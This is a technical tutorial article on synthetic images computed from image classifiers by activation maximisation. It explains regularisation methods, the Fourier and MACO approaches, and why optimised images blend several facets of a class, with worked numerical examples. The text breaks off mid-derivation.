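# Synthetic images that explain image classifiers, and why optimised inputs come out as hybrids

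## What a synthetic explanatory image is meant to show

A synthetic explanatory image is a picture that researchers compute from a trained image classifier to find out what the classifier responds to. A program starts from random noise or a blank field and changes the pixels step by step until one chosen part of the network gives a high value. This procedure is called activation maximisation, and often also feature visualisation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare it to a classic neuroscience experiment. Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for its preferred stimulus, a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Finding a preferred stimulus takes less trial and error in an artificial network, because anyone who has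 the network's weights can calculate which change to an image will raise the response.

The typical user of the method has a classifier that works well enough but does not know what it bases its decisions on. Test accuracy measures little more than the share of photographs it classifies correctly. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a decent accuracy score can hide a software bug that reorders the colour channels of every photograph before it reaches the network. When they trained a network on photographs recoloured in this way, the images they synthesised from it also had the wrong colours, which would reveal the bug.

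### Scores, units and gradients

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet and the test case in much of this literature, takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. The network passes these through a stack of layers made up of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In the earlier hidden layers, the network applies the same small detector at every position of the image, and researchers often treat the whole grid of responses (a channel, or feature map) as a single unit. CaffeNet's output layer has 1,000 units, one for each class in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train it.

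The activation of an output unit is the raw score for its class, or logit. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(class i) = exp(logit i) / Σ exp(logit j), with the sum running over all classes j.

A classifier with three classes might give an image the logits 3 for bell pepper, 1 for cucumber and 0 for lemon. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so bell pepper gets a probability of 84%. If the image is then changed so that the cucumber logit drops to −1 and the lemon logit to −2, the probability of bell pepper rises to 98%, even though its logit is still 3 and the image is no more pepper-like by that measure.

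This is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who first applied activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), chose to raise the logit. They also tried raising the probability, but the pictures were poor. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits, though they suspect this may be only because the softmax is harder to optimise through. However, an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the one for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is unique to hartebeests.

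The remaining idea is the gradient, which is the list of rates at which a class's score changes with each number in the image. Simonyan and colleagues introduce it with a classifier much simpler than a real one, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If the red value of some pixel has a weight of 2, raising that value from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to the score, whatever the other pixel values are. If the blue value of the same pixel has a weight of −1, raising it by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1.

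In a deep network no pixel has a fixed weight. How much a little more red adds to the pepper score depends on everything around it. The same change could affect the score a lot inside a half-formed pepper and not at all in a patch of sky. The gradient describes only small changes to the current image, so it has to be recomputed after each change. This takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives the rates for all 155,000 numbers. Activation maximisation uses these rates to raise the score in small steps, without changing the network's weights.

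### A picture of a class and a heat map of a decision

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. The first use produces the synthetic image described so far. They started with an all-zero image rather than a photograph and adjusted it to raise the logit for a class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The result is meant to represent the class as the network has learned it.

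The second, a saliency map, needs a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score once for that photograph and kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. The resulting heat map is bright where a small change would move the score most, and the bright areas tend to fall on the object. They used these maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and got an error of 46.4% with a network trained only on class labels. The winner's error was 29.9%, but that system was trained with object locations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made a different map of this sort by covering up portions of a photograph and recording how the classifier's output changed.

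Olah and colleagues call the second family of methods attribution and keep "feature visualisation" for the first. A heat map over a photograph of a pepper on a cutting board can show that the pepper mattered and the board did not. It does not show whether the gloss, the colour or the outline mattered, or what would matter in another photograph. A class image may show that glossy skin raises the score, but it cannot explain why a particular photograph got its label.

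### Searching for examples or making them

An obvious alternative to synthesis is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at those that activate a unit most. Many researchers show the top nine. These dataset examples are real photographs, so such inputs are known to occur. Researchers can also look at photographs that activate the unit halfway, whereas optimisation normally produces a single extreme case.

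A photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Nguyen and colleagues add in their survey that the most informative picture may not be in the dataset, and that the nine photographs that activate a unit most may all show one kind of input when the unit responds to several.

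Synthesis can separate objects that often appear together in photographs, because optimisation favours adding an object only if it raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar case in a network that writes captions for images. When they synthesised inputs to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees with no birds. This suggested that the network didn't need a bird to produce the caption. They confirmed it by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. A search for photographs with that caption would mostly have found birds on branches, which would not have revealed the problem.

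A synthesised input can also show what no existing photograph does, such as what raises a classifier's score for "impala" while lowering its score for "hartebeest". With a good enough model of what images look like, it can be made without access to the training set, which a network's owner may not release.

Unlike a dataset example, a synthetic image is not guaranteed to resemble anything real. Optimisation without constraints tends to produce fine-grained noise that CaffeNet classifies as "bell pepper" but no person would. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a penalty or operation that keeps the search away from unnatural inputs. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a scale that runs from unconstrained optimisation to searching the dataset for examples. Stronger constraints give more realistic images but also bring back the misleading correlations that synthesis was supposed to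 remove.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much synthetic images help people in practice. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection and participants could do well by matching similar-looking images. But *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up that tested causal understanding more directly, also found no significant advantage for synthetic images over other kinds of reference image. The captioning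 case shows that synthesis can expose a cause, but these experiments give little reason to think that it routinely does so for an ordinary viewer.

### Facets and the hybrid bell pepper

The ImageNet class "bell pepper" has about 1,300 training photographs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted them by the activations they produce in one of CaffeNet's hidden layers. The kinds of photograph they found included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant and green peppers on a cutting board. One output unit has to respond to all of them, and each kind of input is called a *facet* of the unit. Facets can differ much more than these do. For example, the "grocery store" unit responds both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park.

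Suppose someone synthesises one image for "bell pepper" with the methods in use before 2016. Curved, shiny pieces of pepper, some red and some green, appear all over the frame. Their sizes do not match, and few if any belong to a complete pepper. The background is much the same colour as for any other class. The classifier gives the image a high pepper score, although no training photograph looks like it. An optimised image like this, which combines parts or properties of several facets or training examples, is called a *hybrid image*.

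Simonyan and colleagues remarked in 2013 that a single synthetic image captured different aspects of a class, and did not present this as a fault. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues called the mixtures of colours, parts and scales inappropriate and tried to remove them. Both positions are reasonable. A hybrid image of a bell pepper correctly shows that red skin, green skin and gloss all raise the score. But it is misleading as a picture of what the network recognises as a bell pepper, because it suggests that a pepper may be red and green in patches, or that the network does not represent a whole pepper.

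The second suggestion is harder to dismiss. According to the 2019 survey, the same image of scattered fragments could have either of two causes. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or the fragments may come from the optimisation, which changes pixels one by one and can raise the score more easily by adding another fragment than by completing a pepper.

Hidden units pose a further difficulty because no class label indicates what belongs together. The image synthesised for one unit in CaffeNet's sixth layer seemed to fuse a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that most activated the unit included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues proposed "something underwater" as a description. They could not determine whether the unit represents that broad idea or whether their method had failed to separate its facets. Olah and colleagues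 show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. An image that blends unrelated things may accurately represent such a unit, which the literature calls polysemantic.

### What an EEG recording is

Activation maximisation works on any classifier whose input is a set of numbers that can be changed gradually, including classifiers of brain recordings. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltage over time at many electrodes on the scalp. *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review* defines the signal at each electrode as the difference in potential between it and a reference electrode. The recording is a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. Researchers usually describe the signal as a sum of oscillations, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase (its position in its cycle at a given moment). They group the frequencies into bands. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram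 Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* lists delta as up to 4 Hz (cycles per second), theta as 4 to 7, alpha as 8 to 12 and beta as 13 to 30, though other authors set the boundaries slightly differently. The most common summary, the power spectrum, gives the strength of each frequency but leaves out the phase, as *Monitoring of Anesthesia by Bispectral Analysis of EEG Signals* notes. Two recordings can therefore have identical power in every band but quite different waveforms.

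A classifier may rely on any of these properties. The networks in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization of EEG pathology* (2017) distinguished normal from pathological recordings. Altering the input amplitudes showed that the networks used power in the delta and theta bands, especially at electrodes over the temples. Although anyone can see that a heap of red and green fragments is not a pepper, a trace that combined one patient's slow waves with another's fast waves would still look like an EEG to most people.

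## Running the optimisation and recognising its failures

To run activation maximisation, a researcher chooses a target in the network and a starting image. The researcher then alternates between changing the image in a small step along the gradient and applying a regulariser to keep it readable, usually for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and decides when to stop.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They trained small networks without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12. Starting from random pixel values, they followed the gradient of one hidden unit's activation. After every step they rescaled the image to the average overall intensity of the training examples, since greater contrast alone can raise an activation. They stopped when the activation hardly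 rose any more. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts for each unit led to roughly the same picture. This was no longer true with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classes and replaced the rescaling with a penalty.

### The objective and the update rule

The usual statement of the problem is

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

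Here x is the image, written as a list of numbers, and a(x) is the activation of the target. R(x) is the regulariser's penalty. "Argmax" means the x that makes the bracket largest, and x* is that image. Simonyan and colleagues used the class logit for a(x) and λ‖x‖² for R(x), where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

No formula gives x* directly for a deep network, so a program climbs towards it:

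x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

x(t) is the image after t steps. ∂a/∂x is the gradient of the activation and ∂R/∂x the gradient of the penalty, both computed at the current image. The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers that the researcher picks by trial. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give a second form for regularisers that act on the image directly:

x(t+1) = r(x(t)) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x

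where r is an operation such as a slight blur. This form is more general, because r does not need to have a gradient.

The classifier from the previous section, which gave a pixel's red value a weight of 2 and its blue value a weight of −1, illustrates the rule. Let R(x) be half the sum of the squared values, and let both step sizes be 0.1. If both values start at zero, the first step changes red to 0.2 and blue to −0.1 (a negative value means less blue than average). At the second step the penalty slightly reduces the gain, and the values become 0.38 and −0.19. They settle at 2 and −1, which are the weights. Without the penalty, red would rise for ever. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) derives the general rule that the final image is a multiple of the gradient. For a unit that only adds up weighted pixels, the optimised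 image is therefore a picture of the weights.

In a deep network the objective has many peaks, and optimisation normally ends at one near the starting image. Researchers usually start from random noise because it favours no particular result. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero input, which for their network meant the average training image, and added that average back at the end to get a viewable picture. Some later researchers start from the average of selected photographs to steer the result towards one facet.

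The optimisation has no natural stopping point, so the program can stop when the activation reaches a chosen value or after a fixed number of steps. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, and Olah and colleagues report that results seem to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. An optimised image may therefore fall well short of the best input for the unit.

### Choosing the target

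The target can be a single neuron at one position, a whole channel, a layer or a class. A single neuron responds to only one patch of the image, so its optimised image shows a pattern in that patch. A channel target sums the responses at all positions, so the pattern can appear anywhere and often fills the frame. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use channels. A layer target, known from the DeepDream pictures of 2015, sums the squares of all activations in a layer and brings out whatever the layer already responds to. The resulting image gives an impression of the whole layer but shows little about any one unit.

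For a class, the choice is between the logit and the softmax probability. The previous section showed that the probability of "bell pepper" can rise while its logit stays at 3. A little calculus shows how strong that temptation is. The logarithm of the pepper probability changes by

(1 − p) · (change in the pepper logit) − Σ pⱼ · (change in the logit of rival j)

where p is the current pepper probability and pⱼ that of each rival. With logits of 3 for pepper, 1 for cucumber and 0 for lemon, raising the pepper logit by 0.1 adds about 0.016. Lowering the cucumber logit by 0.2 adds about 0.023. If the pixels allow either change equally easily, the program will choose to remove what looks like cucumber, and the image gains nothing that looks like pepper.

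Maximising the probability p also causes a numerical problem, because its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p. At the start of a run on 1,000 classes, p may be around 0.001, which makes the gradient a thousand times smaller than that of log p, so the image barely changes. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this kind of difficulty, rather than the rival classes, explains the poor pictures that earlier researchers got by maximising probabilities. They recommend maximising log p, which worked well for them. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent method and found it no better than maximising p directly.

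The two findings may not conflict. The good results with the logarithm came from work that used a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images, and Olah and colleagues also say that probabilities become a sound target under such strong regularisation. With hand-written regularisers, the logit is the safer choice. However, the resulting image may fit a similar class equally well, so a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes two antelope classes has to include the other class's logit in the objective.

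### Noise that the classifier scores highly

The first failure is usually unreadable noise, which unconstrained optimisation produces. It looks like coloured static and consists of high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues found that tuning the step size does not help. When the optimisation runs for a long time, some of what the unit detects does appear, but the noise obscures it.

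Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confidently classifiers label optimised images. In their main experiments they used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that score best. For each of the ten handwritten digits, the algorithm took under 50 generations to produce static that a digit network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. When they evolved images from regular, repeating patterns, the median reached 88% in 5,000 generations. They also retrained the digit network with the fooling images as an extra class, and it learned to recognise them, but the algorithm soon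 produced new images that fooled it.

These images are closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are photographs with changes that are too small to notice but make a classifier give the wrong label. The same procedure produces both, and they differ mainly in the starting image. Starting from random noise gives unreadable static, while starting from a photograph of a school bus can give a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the classifier labels "ostrich".

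Both depend on the large number of pixels. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the logit changes at an average rate of 0.01 for each of the 155,000 numbers in CaffeNet's input. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit then adds about 15 to it, provided the rates stay the same over that change. That direction differs from pixel to pixel, so the shifts together look like noise.

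Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, deliberately used this connection. They started from a photograph of a ladybird and raised the logit for "monarch butterfly", limiting the change in each value to 0.01 for one network and 0.05 for another. Thirty steps were enough to change the label. They show only a few such cases, so the experiment demonstrates the link but does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

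The network's structure adds to the problem. Many convolutional layers use a *stride*, meaning they move their detector several pixels at a time. A detector three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but 2, 4 and 6 only once. The backward pass adds a contribution each time a pixel is covered, so the gradient tends to be larger at every second pixel, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a small group of neighbours, has a similar effect because only that activation receives any gradient. Each optimisation step then adds some of this pattern to the image.

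Olah and colleagues think that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation for the static, though they do not claim to understand it fully. The evolved images suggest that there must be other causes, because evolutionary search never uses the gradient and still produced static that classifiers score highly.

### What each regulariser does

The simplest regulariser is the *intensity penalty* λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used, which prevents extreme pixel values. In terms of probability, it amounts to assuming that each pixel varies independently around its average. This is a very weak assumption about photographs, because shuffling all the pixels of a photograph leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty can therefore limit the strength of the noise but cannot be used to distinguish noise from a picture.

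*Total variation* measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. One common version adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and the ones beside and below it. A row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8. The row 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has the same values but a total variation of only 0.6, because it contains a single edge. A penalty on total variation therefore penalises fine noise much more than an outline. For their 2016 images, Nguyen and colleagues ran 100 rounds of total-variation smoothing after every gradient step.

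*Blurring* the image slightly at each step also suppresses noise. It weakens fine patterns more than broad ones, so the optimisation has to rebuild noise after each step, while broad shapes survive. But it weakens real edges too. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour.

With random *jitter, rotation and scaling*, the program shifts, turns or resizes the image by a small random amount before each gradient step, so the result has to activate the target on average over all these versions. A noise pattern that fits the grid of a strided layer stops working when it moves by one pixel, but a picture of a pepper still activates the target after such a shift. In *Feature Visualization*, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to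 8 pixels.

These methods work well together. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and reported clearer images than earlier versions of the method had produced, and such combinations remain standard. *SALVE* (2025) uses an intensity penalty, total variation and random transformations to picture features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations so that few features are active at once. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the plain objective often produces high-frequency artefacts, and uses rotation, scaling and cropping to picture directions in a layer that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse".

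Every regulariser also removes something that the network may use. If a classifier recognises a fabric by its fine weave, a strong smoothing penalty will produce a plain patch of colour, and the viewer may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies only on colour. Repeating a run at several regularisation strengths shows which parts of the image depend on the setting.

### Optimising in a decorrelated Fourier basis

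Instead of penalising noise, a program can make it slower to build. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to alternation between neighbouring pixels. In photographs the broad patterns are strong and the fine ones weak. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise a list of wave strengths, z, from which the program computes the image:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

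F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. The weights w are large for broad waves and small for fine ones, so that the entries of z for typical photographs all vary by about the same amount. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, but the entries of z are close to uncorrelated, hence the name *decorrelated basis*. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together, and Olah and colleagues remove this correlation separately, using measurements from the training set.

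Suppose, for example, that the activation rises at a rate of 1 with the strength of a broad wave and 3 with that of a fine wave. An ordinary step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 of the broad wave and 0.3 of the fine one, which makes the image mostly noise. If the broad wave has a weight of 1 and the fine wave a weight of 0.1, the same step still adds 0.1 of the broad wave but only 0.003 of the fine one. This is because the program applies each weight twice, once when it computes the gradient for z and once when it turns z back into an image.

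This changes the direction of steepest climb, and therefore which starting points lead the program to each peak (the peak's *basin of attraction*). A start that led to a peak made of static may now lead to one with broad shapes. The peaks stay the same if none of the weights is zero. Every image then corresponds to exactly one z and has the same activation in both descriptions, so an image that scored higher than all its neighbours still does. Total variation, by contrast, is part of the objective and moves the peaks.

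Smoothing the gradient rather than the image works on the same principle. Fine detail can still form, but only if the gradient points towards it consistently over many steps. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proposes such a method as an alternative to total variation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image-generating diffusion models, divides the strength of each wave in the gradient by its frequency before each step, which weakens the fine patterns most.

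Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the Fourier basis mainly speeds up optimisation or leads to different maxima. Their runs had not converged, which suggests that speed matters, but the basis also seemed to reduce noise when they turned off every other regulariser. It may protect less against noise in a longer run, since the noisy maxima still exist.

### Deeper networks and vision transformers

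The Fourier basis with random transformations worked on earlier networks but failed on later ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, studied the failure in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strength of each frequency. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They didn't find this excess in older networks such as VGG, and adding more transformations didn't remove it in the newer ones. They tentatively suggest that in very deep networks, the weights on the low frequencies no longer suppress the high ones.

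Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude (strength) of each wave in an image at its average for natural photographs and optimises only the phase, which sets where the wave's crests fall. The program can move the waves around to form edges and objects, but it cannot strengthen the fine ones. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects in images mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight. They kept two random transformations, a crop that covers about a quarter of the image and a little added noise, and ran 256 steps.

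Researchers compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 classes and three networks, using six other classifiers to label the results. One of these classifiers, VGG16, gave the intended label to 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) and 20% of the Fourier images. For images made from a vision transformer, it did so for 50% and 30%. MACO images were also closer to real photographs on two statistical measures, though for the ResNet the two methods differed by less than 2% on one of them. Part of MACO's advantage on these measures comes from its constraint, which copies the average frequencies of the photographs used for comparison.

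Fel and colleagues ran a more convincing test, with people. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy the network would favour. The odds of a right answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over no images. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, whichever images they saw.

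A result from the same work shows why it is risky to judge a run by its score. On another vision transformer, MACO images had an average logit of about 5. Removing the random crop raised it to about 8, and removing the added noise as well raised it to nearly 12, but each change made the images less like real photographs.

MACO also has a drawback. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs to reveal a misleading cue. If a classifier depends on an unusually strong fine texture, MACO cannot reproduce that texture at full strength.

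Zhu and Cangelosi compared four networks, running 1,000 optimisation steps on each with a Fourier description of the image but without MACO's constraint. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybird". MobileNet, the smallest at 4.2 million weights, tended to repeat the insect across the frame. The vision transformer, the largest at 86 million, gave diffuse images without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, and note that larger models seem to give more abstract pictures.

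The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the only transformer was also the largest network. The method itself may also be a cause, given what Fel and colleagues found about Fourier images from transformers. The algorithm that Zhu and Cangelosi print includes no frequency weights. Without such weights, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so simple gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on the pixels. Unless their code includes weights, the random transformations must account for most of the noise reduction. A blurry image from a transformer is therefore weak evidence that its representation of the class is blurry.

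### Diagnosing a bad image

Many of these failures can be recognised by sight, and the table lists the first changes to try. None of these changes reliably removes repeated fragments or mixed facets, which can remain even in a noise-free image.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured static with a very high score | Nothing restrains the high frequencies | Optimise in a weighted Fourier basis and add random jitter; then try total variation |
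| A regular checkerboard or grid | Strides, pooling or the patches of a transformer | Jitter by more than the spacing of the grid; smooth the gradient |
| Extreme or garish colours | No limit on intensity, or correlated colour channels | Add an intensity penalty; decorrelate the colours |
| High probability but little sign of the class | The program has suppressed rival classes | Maximise the logit |
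| The image scores equally well for a similar class | The logit ignores rivals | Subtract the rival's logit, or use the log of the probability with a stronger image prior |
| The image hardly changes from the start | The softmax gradient is close to zero, or the steps are too small | Switch to the logit; increase the step size |
| Soft blobs without edges | The smoothing is too strong | Reduce it, use a bilateral filter, or smooth the gradient instead of the image |
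| Clear images from an older network, noise from a deeper one | The Fourier weights no longer hold back fine waves | Fix the magnitudes and optimise only the phases, as in MACO |
| Different starts give different images | The objective has several peaks | Show several results with their scores instead of choosing one |

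## Why one optimised image combines several training examples

Regularisers can remove the static from an optimised image and still leave pieces of red and green pepper scattered across it. This mixture comes partly from training, because a classifier's weights combine what it learned from many examples. It also comes partly from the search, which moves towards the highest score, because a combination of two examples may score higher than either one. Both effects appear in a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

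### A linear classifier worked by hand

In this hypothetical example, each "image" has only three pixels. The class has two training examples, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), which can stand for a red pepper and a green one. The only example outside the class is (0,0,1). The logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and all the weights start at zero.

Logistic regression turns the logit into a probability and changes the weights to reduce the error. One step of size 1, summed over the examples, is

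w ← w + Σ (y − p) · x

where y is 1 for an example of the class and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the classifier currently gives it. With zero weights, every p is 0.5. Each pepper therefore adds half of itself to the weights, and the third example subtracts half of itself:

w = 0.5·(1,0,0) + 0.5·(0,1,0) − 0.5·(0,0,1) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

Both peppers now have a logit of 0.5 and the third example has −0.5, so the classifier gets all three right.

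Activation maximisation then searches for the input with the highest logit. For a fair comparison, the input must have a length of 1, like the training examples (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared values). The best input for a linear classifier points in the same direction as its weights. Dividing w by its length, 0.866, gives (0.577, 0.577, −0.577). This input has a logit of 0.866, against 0.5 for either real pepper. It is a weighted blend of the whole training set, with equal amounts of red and green and some of the third example subtracted, so it matches none of the training examples.

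If pixel values cannot go below zero, the best input still combines both peppers. It is (0.707, 0.707, 0), and its logit of 0.707 is higher than either pepper's. More training does not change the best input, because the weights grow but their direction never changes. At the second step, the model gives each pepper a probability of 0.62, so the update adds 0.38 times each pepper to the weights and subtracts 0.38 times the third example.

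The blend's advantage grows with the number of examples. Suppose the class has 100 training examples, each with its own pixel. After one step, each example has a logit of 0.5, while an even blend of all 100 with a length of 1 has a logit of 5.

Linear classifiers trained on photographs show the same effect. The lecture notes *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) point out that the weights for "horse", displayed as a picture, seem to show a two-headed horse. The training photographs include horses facing left and horses facing right, and the classifier has only one set of weights for both.

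### What carries over to deep networks

With more training, the weights of a linear classifier like this one approach the maximum-margin solution, up to scale, as *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) describes. This solution consists of the smallest weights that put every training example's logit on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. In the hand-worked case, these weights are (1, 1, −1), which is again a blend of the training examples.

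A related result holds for many deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned it into an equation that they could solve for the training images:

θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∂Φ(xᵢ)/∂θ

θ is the list of all the network's weights, up to an overall scale. Φ(xᵢ) is the network's output for training image i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class. The derivative lists how much that output changes with each weight. The coefficients λᵢ are positive only for the images nearest the decision boundary, where the network's output is closest to zero, and are zero for all others. The equation assumes a network without skip connections and with almost no bias terms, trained in very small steps until its error nearly vanishes.

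In a linear classifier the derivative is the training example itself, so the equation reduces to the blend worked out above. In a deep network the derivative is a much longer list of numbers that depends on which units the image activates. The weights still combine contributions from many images, but it may be possible to separate them again.

This is because the linear classifier's three weights give too few equations to determine the nine pixel values of its training set. By contrast, Haim and colleagues trained a network with about 4 million weights to tell animals from vehicles, using 500 images of 32 by 32 pixels that contained only about 1.5 million numbers. After a million passes through these images, they searched for 1,000 candidate images, with coefficients, that would satisfy the equation, and repeated the search 100 times with different settings. Many candidates ended as noise,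 but dozens were slightly noisy copies of actual training images. The network had not stored these images in any obvious place. Of the 1,000 units in its first layer, at most three or four had weights that resembled a training image.

Haim and colleagues also applied activation maximisation to their networks. On photographs and handwritten digits, it produced only noisy or blurred representatives of each class. In a two-dimensional test with 20 training points on a circle, it found 7 of the points, while solving the equation recovered all 20. The weights therefore contained information about individual examples that activation maximisation did not recover, so a hybrid image is poor evidence that the network has kept only a blend of its training examples.

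Nobody has shown this for a network like CaffeNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the recovery method to classifiers with more than two classes, and a 2024 follow-up extended it to transfer learning, where a new classifier builds on an existing network. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), however, all these recovery methods remain limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks.

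Blends of training images can also solve the equation. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that if two training images have the same label and activate exactly the same units, a weighted average of the two can replace them without violating the equation. For example, the linear classifier's first training step would have produced the same weights from a single pepper at (0.5, 0.5, 0), counted twice. A ReLU network responds linearly to images that activate the same units, so its weights don't show whether it was trained on two such images or on their average.

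Haim and colleagues guided their search by assuming a valid range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues weakened this assumption by adding a constant to all the training pixels before training, without accounting for the shift in the search. Many of the images the search then found looked like averages of several training photographs. In another test, with artificial data, searches from different starting points satisfied the equation almost equally well, but their results were at very different distances from the actual training examples. Recovering separate images therefore requires some knowledge of what the images look like, in addition to the weights.

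Training can also average examples within individual hidden units. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer ReLU network with two classes, each made up of several clusters of examples. The clusters' centres are at right angles to one another, like the red and green peppers in the hand-worked example. A network with a separate hidden unit for each cluster would classify this data very well, but the paper proves that ordinary training instead brings the weights of every hidden unit for a class close to the average of that class's cluster centres. The input that such a network scores highest for a class is an even blend of all the clusters in that class.

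Labelling each training example with its cluster, not just its class, produced units that each matched a single cluster. The same contrast appeared with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Retraining the last two layers of an existing network with the classes merged into two groups of five produced weights that matched all five classes in a group about equally. With the original ten labels, each set of weights matched mainly one class.

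The label "bell pepper" is like the merged labels because training never requires the network to distinguish red peppers from green ones. But the proof covers only a shallow network with a fixed output layer, very small starting weights and far more input values than clusters. Li and colleagues only conjecture that something similar but more complicated happens in larger networks.

### When a blend scores higher than a pure facet

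Even a network with separate detectors for red and green peppers can produce a hybrid image. It depends on how the later layers combine the detectors' outputs. The next example is again an illustration with invented numbers. Let a be the strength of the red-pepper pattern in an image and b the strength of the green one, neither below zero, with

a² + b² ≤ 1

as a limit on the total contrast. A pure red pepper has a = 1 and b = 0. An even blend has a = b = 0.707.

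Suppose first that the logit is a + b. The pure facet scores 1 and the blend scores 1.414. Under the limit, reducing a from 1 to 0.995 lets b rise from 0 to 0.1, which increases the logit to 1.095. The search therefore keeps adding green until the two patterns are equally strong.

Now suppose that the logit is

(1/β) · ln(e^(βa) + e^(βb))

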